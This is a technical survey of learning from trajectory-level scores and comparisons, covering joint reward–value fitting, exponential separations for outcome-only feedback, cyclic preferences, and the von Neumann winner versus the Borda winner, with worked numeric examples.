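The preference for high values makes f's estimate at the start roughly at least as high as the best possible value. It can exceed the policy's true value only if f is inconsistent with R or R's totals are too high. The error then shows up in new data and counts against the pair (f, R) in later rounds. R doesn't have to match the true step rewards, as long as its totals are right.

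Without the switch to a reference policy, an overestimate on an early step could always cancel an underestimate on a later one, leaving both errors undetected. Moving the switch by one step isolates the effect of one more choice, so the learner only has to cover state–action pairs, not whole trajectories.

The algorithm needs about C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d is the number of parameters in the candidate functions and a trajectory's total reward is at most 1. (If each step could earn up to 1, the bound would be H² times as large.) GOLF's bound for per-step rewards is smaller by a factor of H. The two algorithms use about the same number of rounds, but this one runs H episodes per round. Both bounds are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the extra factor is necessary.

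With comparison feedback, the learner runs the reference policy alongside each episode and asks the judge which of the two trajectories is better. It fits R with a logistic loss and maximizes f's advantage over the reference policy. If it maximized f's value instead, it could raise that value just by adding a constant to the rewards, which comparisons can't detect.

The bound keeps its form but gains a factor of about 4e^(2β)/β², where β measures how sharply the judge distinguishes total rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. The factor is smallest at β = 1, where it is about 30. Larger values of β lead to the same saturation problem as before, this time with an opponent that never improves. For example, an ordinary Bradley–Terry judge of a ten-step task with rewards of up to 1 per step corresponds to β = 10, which makes the factor about 19 million.

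### A fitted reward that never gets corrected

It would be simpler to fit the step rewards to the scores first and then explore as if they were correct. Chen and colleagues give an example where this fails forever. The task has two steps, and only the second action matters. There are two candidate rewards:

| Second action | Total under the true reward | Total under the rival reward |
|---|---|---|
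| A | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.00 + 0.38 = 0.38 |
| B | 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39 | 0.00 + 0.39 = 0.39 |

Both rewards predict 0.39 for B, so they fit the data equally well as long as the learner has only tried B. If the fitting step picks the rival, B looks best, so the learner keeps choosing B, loses 0.01 in every episode, and never gets a score that would rule out the rival. GOLF's own optimism doesn't help, because it applies to the value functions and takes the fitted reward as given.

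Joint fitting avoids this problem. Once the data have ruled out inconsistent value functions, the predicted value is 0.40 under the true reward and only 0.39 under the rival, so the learner tries A. If the rival had been correct, the learner would have found that out too, from the score of 0.38.

The learner fails because it fits a reward to data that weren't collected to identify the reward. REGIME, the method of Zhan and colleagues described earlier, also fits the reward before choosing its final policy, but it first runs policies that cover every direction in which the rewards could differ.

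### Deterministic transitions need only a value function

Joint fitting requires solving a difficult optimization problem in each round. It also requires value functions rich enough to express one step of planning under any candidate reward. When transitions are deterministic, Chen and colleagues can drop both requirements. An action's reward is then exactly its value minus the value of the next state, so a value function already implies a reward for every step. Adding these up gives

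predicted score = best possible score − the sum of what each choice gave up.

The courier's best score is 1.5. Bridge–locker loses nothing at the first step and 0.5 at the second, so its predicted score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The learner repeatedly looks for a value function that predicts the scores well and assigns a high value to the start, then follows that function's policy for one whole episode.

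The bound grows as H⁴ instead of H³, but the method needs no separate class of rewards. With random transitions, the formula would fail because scores would also depend on luck. For example, the courier's ferry has a value of 0.75, but its trajectories score either 1.5 or 0.

Text generation has deterministic transitions, so the method applies in principle. But because the state contains all the text so far, coverability can grow exponentially with length unless the candidate policies are restricted.

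### Two rewards whose sum hides the answer

A problem can also be easy because its rewards have a simple form, even if it has too many states and actions to cover. Chen and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear when the learner sees only each trajectory's total reward.

Their problem has two steps and transitions that the learner knows. At the first step, the learner picks a direction a from a large set of unit vectors in d dimensions. The choice becomes the next state, and the second action has no effect. One direction in the set, v, is the hidden target. Write x for the alignment ⟨a, v⟩, which is 1 if a = v and at most 1 − ε for any other direction in the set. The rewards are

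- first step: (1 + x + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)) / 3
- second step: (1 − x) / 3

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so here it is nonzero only if a = v. The two x terms cancel in the total. The table shows the rewards for ε = 1/3.

| Alignment with the target | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the target itself) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
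| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With per-step rewards, the learner can see how close each choice is to the target. Using the second reward alone, it faces a linear bandit problem, which existing algorithms solve in about d²/ε² episodes, where ε is now the desired accuracy. When the learner sees only the total reward, every wrong choice looks the same, so it can only try directions until it finds v by chance.

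The number of directions can grow as 1.5^(d/2), which is about 640 million for d = 100. Without noise, a learner with per-step rewards could find v by trying 100 independent directions and solving the resulting equations, while a learner with exact totals would have to try about 320 million directions on average. So noise doesn't cause the separation, and neither does a long horizon, fixed data or an unknown environment.

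Learning from the total is a ReLU bandit problem, which theorists already knew to be hard. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that finding a nearly best action can take about (1/ε)^(d−2) samples when the reward is a one-layer ReLU network. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a lower bound that grows as e^(d/8), and points out that the problem becomes easy if the ReLU term has the opposite sign. The learner then only has to avoid a small dip in a flat reward, instead of having to find a small peak.

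Each individual reward is a linear function passed through a curve that is never flat. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that if the curve's slope stays away from zero, the number of parameters limits the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep being surprised. With a ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, the eluder dimension can be exponentially larger. In Chen and colleagues' example, adding the rewards cancels the parts that kept each curve from being flat and leaves only the ReLU. This can't happen when every step's reward is linear in known features, because a sum of linear functions is still linear, which is why the regret bounds for tabular and linear rewards are polynomial.

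The example is consistent with the coverability bound. The learner can reach any of the 640 million directions with certainty, so C_cov is at least 640 million, and the bound is just as large. A learner with per-step rewards can succeed because there are few places to go or because the rewards have a simple form, but only the first is sure to help when the learner sees only totals.

### When a single mistake makes the score zero

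So far the score has been a sum of the step rewards, at least on average. Ren and Xie also study problems where the outcome combines the step rewards in other ways and the learner tries to maximize the outcome itself. In their all-success problem, each step is either right or wrong, and the outcome is 1 only if every step is right.

Their example uses the coin-toss chain from the previous section. One of the two actions at each step is right, and the learner doesn't know which. State–action concentrability is still only 2, but just one trajectory in 2^H succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that with n recorded trajectories, any learner's expected loss is, in the worst case, at least

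(1/4)(1 − n·2^(1−H)).

The best policy earns 1. For H = 20, the table shows how much the label matters when the recorded actions stay the same.

| Label | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong at each step | 1 |
| Number of right steps | About 20 |
| 1 if all steps are right, otherwise 0 | At least 262,144 for an expected loss of 1/8 |

With two actions per step, learning that one is wrong shows that the other is right, so one trajectory with step labels is enough. If the learner instead receives only the number of right steps in each trajectory, it can still solve for the twenty unknowns, because that number is a sum. Receiving one number per trajectory therefore isn't enough to cause the exponential difficulty, which also requires an outcome that isn't a sum.

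The bound is also conservative because its proof considers only two possible answers at a time. If all 2^20 sequences are equally likely to be right, a learner can only guess among the sequences it hasn't seen until it sees a success. Its expected loss after n trajectories is about e^(−n/2^20), which falls to 1/8 only when n reaches 2.2 million.

Letting the learner choose its own actions would help little, because each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a similar result for a learner that chooses which strings of H bits to score. With only outcome rewards, the learner can need a number of evaluations proportional to a measure of trajectory coverage, which can be as large as 2^H. Ren and Xie's chain has a coverability of only 2, but the guarantee of Chen and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because that guarantee assumes the score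 is a sum of step rewards.

Binary labels don't cause the exponential gap either. The learner that Chatterji and colleagues study also sees only success or failure, but every improvement makes its success a little more likely. In the all-success problem, getting 19 steps right produces the same failure label as getting none right.

The lower bound also depends on how the data was collected. If the data policy chose the right action 95% of the time, about 36% of trajectories would succeed, and a single success would reveal the right action at every step. Ren and Xie compare the all-success outcome to mathematical reasoning in language models, where a solution counts only if every step is correct. For such tasks, the lower bound is relevant when the model almost never produces a correct solution, not when it already succeeds fairly often.

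### Which other outcomes are learnable

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify a group of learnable outcomes. The first, κ, measures how much step rewards can differ when their outcomes are similar. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of the average squared difference between their step rewards to the average squared difference between their outcomes, with both averages taken over the records. On the chain, two candidates that disagree about all twenty steps produce different outcomes on only two of the 2^20 trajectories, so κ is at least 10 million. If the outcome were the number of right steps, the ratio for these two candidates would be 1.

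The other coefficient, χ, measures how much information is lost in planning. Planning combines each step's reward with the value of what follows. When the two are added, changing the reward by 1 always changes the result by 1, so χ = 1. In the all-success problem, the reward is instead multiplied by the chance of getting all later steps right. If the policy guesses at random, that chance is about two in a million at the first of twenty steps, so a right first step and a wrong one have almost the same value.

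A generalized version of OPAC, their algorithm for recorded totals, needs polynomially many trajectories if both coefficients are polynomial in H, the learner knows the rule that combines the rewards, and the outcome depends linearly on the value of the remaining steps.

Other outcomes can also lose information. In a "game over" task, an episode stops counting after the first reward that isn't positive. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give the same outcome as ten rewards of 0.1, although the first trajectory failed and the second made steady progress. Per-step rewards would distinguish them at the first step.

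A problem can have a large κ and still be easy. Ren and Xie give an example where the outcome is the largest reward in the trajectory, and the last step always earns the maximum of 1. The earlier rewards never affect the outcome, so κ is infinite. But every policy that the records cover gets an outcome of 1, so there is nothing to learn. κ measures how hard it is to recover the step rewards, which can be much harder than finding a good policy.

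### Why comparisons don't avoid the problem

Both separations concern numeric labels, so they come from judging whole trajectories rather than from comparing them. They also hold for comparisons, because a learner can use exact scores to generate comparisons. An algorithm that needed only polynomially many comparisons would therefore also work with polynomially many scores. The all-success labels are exact, so this argument applies to them directly.

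Chen and colleagues' proof uses noisy scores, but exact scores don't help either until the learner finds the target. A Bradley–Terry judge picks between two wrong directions with equal probability, and it picks the target over a wrong direction only 53% of the time. The learner would need about 1,300 comparisons between the target and a wrong direction for this advantage to equal two standard errors.

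Comparing single steps would remove the exponential difficulty. In the all-success problem, a Bradley–Terry judge who compares the two actions at one step picks the right one 73% of the time. Taking the majority of 45 answers per step (900 in total) would identify all twenty right actions with about 99% probability. In the two-step problem, comparing second-step rewards would show which of two directions is closer to the target.

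The exponential lower bound of Liu and colleagues has the opposite cause: it comes from saturated yes-or-no labels, and numeric totals remove it.

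## Preferences that no reward function can produce

The results described so far assume that a hidden reward generates the judge's answers. No reward function can generate cyclic preferences, which can arise within one person or from pooling several people's answers.

### Cycles in one person's choices

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who picks the more intelligent of two job applicants, or the more experienced one if their test scores are too close for the difference to be meaningful. Suppose differences of up to 3 points don't count, and three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126, with six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third for their greater experience, but the third to the first for the higher score.

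Tversky produced such cycles in an experiment with five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4. Neighboring gambles differed by 25 cents and a barely visible change in the odds. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight whose early choices suggested a rule like the employer's, then asked each about every pair 20 times. One student chose the larger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbors, but preferred the $4 gamble to the $5 gamble 85% of the time. For five of the eight students, the cycles were too strong to attribute to chance.

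In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object that a person can have consistent preferences that change from day to day. They imagine an adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to that day's classroom. Over many weeks the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, though she has a consistent ranking each day. A ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so if a person always follows some ranking, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found about as many violations of this limit as chance would produce.

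Their argument defends people's rationality, but it doesn't help a learner that fits a single reward, because the adviser's choice frequencies still form a cycle.

### Cycles from pooling consistent people

Different people can produce the same pattern as one person on different days. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ana ranks three colors red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Their pooled answers contain a cycle, although each person is consistent.

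Such cycles seem to be rare in political elections, according to the evidence reviewed in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). Most elections have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. But Condorcet winners become less common as the number of options grows. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50, and a language model has far more than 50 possible responses to most prompts.

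### What a fitted reward does with a cycle

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Under any increasing link function, A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities would imply that A beats C about 90% of the time, but A beats C only 40% of the time.

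These probabilities add up to 2.1, so pooling judges with consistent preferences can't fully explain them, and at least a tenth of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves. For example, 40% of the judges could rank the options A, B, C, 20% could rank them B, C, A, and 30% could rank them C, A, B, while the other 10% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A learner can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward to these answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem showing that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each option, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is its average win rate against the options it could face. The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Otherwise, raising or lowering that option's reward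 would improve the fit.

If the learner samples all pairs equally, A has a Borda score of 0.60, while B and C each have 0.45. The fitted rewards of B and C are therefore equal, and the fitted reward of A is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 60% |
| B against C | 70% | 50% |
| C against A | 60% | 40% |

A learner that maximizes this reward always picks A, although C usually beats it.

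The learned reward also depends on which pairs the judge sees. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this always happens when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly. Suppose the learner draws both options in each pair independently. If it draws C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, B gets the highest reward. If it draws A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C gets the highest reward. So even with unlimited answers from the same judge, any of the three options can get the highest reward.

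### The von Neumann winner

Another approach is to look for a policy that no other policy usually beats. Here every single option loses to some other option, but a random mixture can avoid losing. A policy that picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2 beats A exactly half the time:

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5.

The same calculation gives a probability of one half against B and against C, and so against any mixture of the three, which makes this policy the von Neumann winner.

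The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a von Neumann winner. It is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. Since one side's losses are the other side's wins, the gap equals twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. Wang and colleagues call a policy an ε-approximate von Neumann winner if its gap is at most ε.

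| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 80% | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 70% | 0.40 |
| A, B and C equally often | A | 57% | 0.13 |
| A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | None | 50% | 0 |

A von Neumann winner always exists when there are finitely many options. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a policy, possibly random, and the judge decides who wins. Let v be the highest chance of winning that the first player can guarantee. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the second player can limit the first player's chance of winning to v. But both players have the same options, so the second player can also guarantee winning with probability v, which limits the first player's chance to 1 − v. These two limits must be equal, so v is one half.

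The idea is older than its name. Voting theorists call it "maximal lotteries." Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) reports that Kreweras's version counted only which option wins each vote, not the margin. That version would give A, B and C a probability of one third each.

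*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" and extended the idea to learners that see some context, such as a search query, before acting. The paper treats each rule for choosing actions from contexts as a single option, so the winner is a random mixture of rules. This winner exists even if no single rule beats all the others.

### Why choose the von Neumann winner

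Brandl and colleagues defend maximal lotteries with two requirements for combining people's rankings:

- Population-consistency: if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of one option should not change the probabilities of the other options. The variants should share their option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

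They prove that no rule without lotteries meets both requirements, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule with lotteries that does. The proof also assumes some technical conditions, such as continuity. Brandl and Brandt extend the result to elections with a finite number of voters, but show that it requires an unlimited number of possible options.

Composition-consistency matters for language models, which often produce several versions of the same answer. In the running example, adding two exact copies of C reduces A's Borda score to 0.50 and raises B's to 0.575, so B replaces A as the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner still gives C and its copies a total probability of one half. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can affect the lottery, no matter how similar they are.

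Maximal lotteries also choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, while choosing the option with the highest Borda score may not. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Three of them rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first, but red has the higher Borda score because it wins 7 individual comparisons to blue's 6. Without green, blue would have the higher score.

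Whether this is a flaw in the Borda score depends on what the learner is supposed to achieve. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda score favors compromises over options that a narrow majority likes and others dislike. Here, two of the five rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last.

### Objections to the von Neumann winner

The von Neumann winner can include unpopular options. In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time, but the von Neumann winner still picks B one time in six because B does well against C. But an option gets no probability if everyone prefers the same alternative to it, as Brandl and colleagues explain. They also acknowledge that randomizing would be highly controversial in a presidential election. It is easier to accept for repeated decisions, such as where to have lunch with colleagues.

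A more serious objection is that the von Neumann winner ignores how strongly people prefer an option. If 51% of people slightly prefer one of two responses and 49% strongly prefer the other, it always picks the first. When preferences form a cycle, the size of each majority can affect the mixture, but that size reflects only how many people prefer an option.

Any method that sees only comparisons has some version of this problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and coauthors on how much average reward such methods can lose. These results are for a model in which each person has a private reward between 0 and 1 for every response and answers comparisons by the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness η. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward the method achieves.

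For large η, the von Neumann winner's worst-case distortion is about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee less. The Borda winner's worst-case distortion is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². The von Neumann winner's worst-case distortion is therefore high, but lower than that of a fitted Bradley–Terry reward.

### When a reward exists but outcomes are random

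The von Neumann winner can also be a poor choice when every outcome has a well-defined reward. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble earns 0.01 with probability 51% and loses 100 otherwise. An error-free judge who sees one outcome of each prefers the gamble 51% of the time, so always gambling is the von Neumann winner, even though its average reward is about −49.

With a Bradley–Terry judge, the gain must be larger. The judge would choose a gain of 0.01 over 0 only slightly more than half the time, but would almost never choose a large loss over 0, so the gamble would lose most comparisons. For the gamble to win at least half of them however large the loss, the gain must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

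Random outcomes can even create cycles between policies when a single reward explains every comparison between trajectories. Consider three policies and an error-free judge:

| Policy | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P | Always 2 | 2.0 |
| Q | 3 with probability 60%, otherwise 0 | 1.8 |
| R | 4 with probability 40%, otherwise 1 | 2.2 |

Q beats P 60% of the time, P beats R 60% of the time, and R beats Q 64% of the time. R has the highest average reward, but the von Neumann winner picks P about 41% of the time and Q and R about 29% each. Its average reward is 2.0.

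Mathematicians call such cycles the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. People may also have cyclic preferences about such gambles. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed reflected people's actual preferences, not noise.

Wang and colleagues note that if the preferences come from a reward and the transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the reward-optimal policy, since the best policy then always produces the top-ranked trajectory. With random transitions, maximizing the chance of being preferred is a different goal from maximizing average reward.

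### The cost of looking for the Borda winner

A learner could instead look for the option with the highest Borda score, which exists for any table of preferences. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, study this goal in dueling bandits with K options. The learner's regret in a round is the best Borda score minus the average score of the two options it picked. They prove that the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows as K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With numeric rewards, it grows as √(KT).

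The proof of the lower bound divides the options into a good half and a bad half. Options from the same half are evenly matched. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. That option therefore has the highest Borda score, even though it is evenly matched with the other good options.

The learner gains no information from comparing two good options, because each is equally likely to win. To find the special option, it must compare good options with bad ones. Good options have Borda scores of about 0.7 and bad ones about 0.3, so each of these comparisons adds about 0.2 to the regret, even after the learner knows which options are bad. A learner with numeric rewards can test the good options directly, which adds only about ε to the regret each time it tries one that isn't the best.

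| | Numeric rewards | Comparisons, Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Regret per informative trial | About ε | About 0.2 |
| Trials needed | About K/ε² | About K/ε² |
| Regret from exploring | About K/ε | About K/ε² |
| Regret from never finding the best option | About εT | About εT |
| Regret at the hardest ε | √(KT) | K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| For K = 10 and T = 1 million | 3,200 | 21,500 |

The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to preferences that may change from round to round, but the hard example uses fixed preferences. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a lower bound that grows as T^(2/3) for fixed preferences, in a model where d features describe the options.

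The example needs preferences that no reward function could produce. If a reward function made the special option do better against bad options, that option would also do better against good ones. The learner could then find it by comparing good options with each other, which adds little regret. This is why dueling bandits with a hidden reward can match the √T regret rate of numeric bandits.

The extra regret also comes from choosing the Borda score as the goal. In the same example, every good option at least ties with every other option, so each good option is a von Neumann winner. A learner whose goal was to find a von Neumann winner could settle on any of them.

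The table also shows a difference only in how much the learner loses on each trial, not in how many trials it needs. If the learner's choices during training don't matter, it can compare random pairs and find the Borda winner after about K/Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the gap between the two highest Borda scores. The number of trials needed to find the best option from noisy numeric rewards grows at the same rate.

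## Learning a policy from preferences without a reward

The von Neumann winner is the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Finding it takes only a little algebra when there are three options and the win rates are known. A reinforcement learner has to find it in an unfamiliar environment, from binary comparisons of trajectories instead of rewards. Most methods treat the problem as a game in which the payoff is the probability of being preferred.

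### Two copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues have two players each run an episode in a separate copy of the environment, and the judge compares the two trajectories. Each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory. This is the game from the proof that a von Neumann winner always exists. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

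The players must not see each other's copies of the environment. In the earlier example, the judge usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A player that saw its opponent choose A would pick C and win most of the time, but its strategy would be useless in a single environment with no opponent to watch. Wang and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium among policies that depend only on a player's own trajectory.

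### When only the final state matters

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen, and the judge compares only the final states of the two kitchens. Wang and colleagues can then use an existing type of algorithm, designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. They run two copies of it, and each round has three steps:

1. Each algorithm chooses a policy and runs it for one episode.
2. The judge compares the two final states. Let y be 1 if the first wins and 0 if the second wins.
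3. The first algorithm receives y as the reward for its last action, and the second receives 1 − y. All earlier rewards are zero.

After K rounds, the learner keeps every policy that the first algorithm used and picks one at random before each new episode.

This extends the Sparring method for bandits to many steps. The algorithms must handle changing rewards because the same fairly clean kitchen often wins against a poor opponent but rarely against a good one.

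Low regret means each player won almost as often as the best fixed policy would have against the same opponents. The sum of the two players' regret bounds limits the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. If each algorithm's regret is at most βK^(1−c) with high probability, then K = (4β/ε)^(1/c) rounds reduce the gap to ε. For algorithms whose regret grows as √K, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε², the usual rate for noisy numeric rewards.

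With S states, A actions, H steps and a gap of ε, an algorithm from 2019 has a bound of about S²AH³/ε² rounds. For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 50 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The judge answers one question per round, so the number of questions grows with the number of episodes. The P2R interface for reward-based preferences avoids this by reusing earlier answers.

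A learner could reuse answers here too if there were few final states. With ten final states, for example, there are 45 pairs. Asking about each pair 1,600 times would measure every win rate to within about 0.025 (two standard errors), and errors of that size change the gap by at most 0.05. The learner could then generate all further answers itself, so the judge would answer 72,000 questions instead of 50 million.

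The random mixture of K policies is awkward to store, but with finitely many states the learner can replace it with a single policy. The learner runs the mixture, records how often it takes each action in each state, and uses those frequencies as the new policy. Wang and colleagues prove that this at most doubles the gap. It needs no more answers from the judge, but by the calculation in their proof it needs about SAH²/ε² extra episodes (their lemma omits the H²).

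### What newer algorithms would give

The same method works for large problems whose transitions are linear in d known features. The chance of winning after the last action is then also linear in those features, so existing algorithms apply. This structure matters because, in a related class of problems, regret must grow with the number of states if the rewards have no structure, as Liu (2024) shows in *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback*.

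When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, the algorithm they used for the linear case had regret of about dH²K^(6/7), which leads to d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ rounds. Halving the gap would take 128 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times at the 1/ε² rate. Later algorithms have lower regret:

- Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, reached K^(3/4) efficiently and √K with an algorithm that is too slow to run.
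- Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, reached √K in polynomial time, even when the learner sees only each episode's total loss.
- Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, reached √K with a method that evaluates each policy using later episodes, while the learner continues to update its policy.

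The table applies the formula of Wang and colleagues to the efficient algorithms, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Rounds for a gap of ε | For d = 5, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by Wang and colleagues | dH²K^(6/7) | d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Liu, Wei and Zimmert | d^1.5·H³K^(3/4) | d⁶H¹²/ε⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Liu, Wei and Zhou | d⁵H^4.5·√K | d¹⁰H⁹/ε² | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
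| Kulkarni and colleagues | d³H⁴√K | d⁶H⁸/ε² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The last three rows are projections because these papers assume that an adversary fixes all the losses before the first episode, whereas in the game the opponent's policy depends on earlier results. The bounds in the second and third rows also hold only on average, but the formula requires bounds that hold with high probability.

For finitely many states, the new regret bound from Kulkarni and colleagues would give SAH⁵/ε² rounds, where S now counts the states at all steps together. The older algorithm gives S²AH²/ε² in this notation, so the new bound is smaller only if S exceeds H³, which is 1,000 states for a ten-step task. But the new regret bound's growth in S, A and K matches a lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed rewards. Rewards that change therefore don't have to make learning much slower, except perhaps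 in long episodes.

### Judging whole trajectories

If the judge considers the whole trajectory, the chance of winning depends on more than the last state and action, so the previous method doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues instead adapt OMLE, the optimistic method that they also used for reward-based preferences. Each candidate explanation of the data now pairs a model of the environment with a table of preferences instead of a reward. In each round, the method does the following:

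1. Find the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate under the most favorable remaining explanation.
2. Find the opponent that does best against this policy, under the explanation most favorable to the opponent.
3. Run both policies and ask the judge to compare the two trajectories.
4. Discard the explanations that now fit the data badly.

In many standard problems, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε² times the complexity of the two classes of candidates. For preferences, that complexity is d_M·ln|M|, where |M| is the number of candidate tables and d_M is their eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues don't give a running time, and the first two steps require searching over all policies and all remaining explanations.

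The complexity factor can also be very large. If the judge prefers one exact sequence of actions and is indifferent between all the others, the learner can find that sequence only by trial and error, as in the all-success problem. A reward could also produce these preferences, so the difficulty comes from allowing arbitrary judgments of whole trajectories, not from cyclic preferences.

In their 2022 paper on general function classes, Chen and colleagues had already proved that regret can be kept to √K growth for general trajectory preferences, with a nearly matching lower bound in the linear case. They assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this is always true if the policy may be random. Chen and colleagues define regret as the total amount by which this policy's win rate against the learner's policies exceeds one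 half.

That measure can be low for a bad policy when preferences form a cycle. In the A–B–C example, the von Neumann winner beats each option exactly half the time, so a learner that always chose A would have no regret, even though C beats A 60% of the time. The duality gap reveals this weakness because it measures performance against the strongest opponent. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also avoids the problem by measuring regret against the fixed policy that would have done best against the learner's whole sequence of policies.

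### One learner playing against itself

Wang and colleagues left open whether an ordinary single-player problem could replace the game. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that one learner is enough if it plays against itself. Two identical algorithms with the same starting policy would receive the same feedback and stay identical, so only one needs to run.

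A more direct argument starts from the fact that a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. If the learner has low regret, no fixed policy would have won much more than half the time against the learner's sequence of policies. This means no policy can win much more than half the time against their average, so the average is close to a von Neumann winner.

This answers only part of the open question, because the reward for a trajectory is its win rate against the current policy, so it changes as the policy changes. A fixed reward can't replace it. The mixture of A, B and C would maximize a fixed reward only if all three options had the same reward, but then every other policy would be equally good.

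The main theorem in Swamy and colleagues assumes that the learner sees exact win rates, though they extend the argument to individual comparisons. For a task with H steps and A actions, their method comes within 8H√(ln A/T) of the winner after T iterations, with preferences measured from −1 to 1. With ten steps and five actions, about a million iterations are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Each iteration requires the expected win rate after every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, and no other pair differs by more than that margin, the error shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

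The practical version, SPO, is much simpler:

1. Keep a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100.
2. Compare each new trajectory with those in the queue, and calculate its win rate.
3. Divide this win rate equally among the trajectory's steps, and train any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

Dividing the reward equally among the steps doesn't change which policies are best, since the total stays the same. But it doesn't show which step made the trajectory win. The judge also has to answer dozens of questions about each trajectory, so it has to be a program or a trained model rather than a person.

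Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a learner that fitted a reward to comparisons and kept updating it. Both learned from simulated judges. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while the reward-based learner settled on a single option. When the preferences came from a true reward, SPO did as well or better. But when the judge's answers were sometimes wrong, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, because it has no fitted reward to average out the errors.

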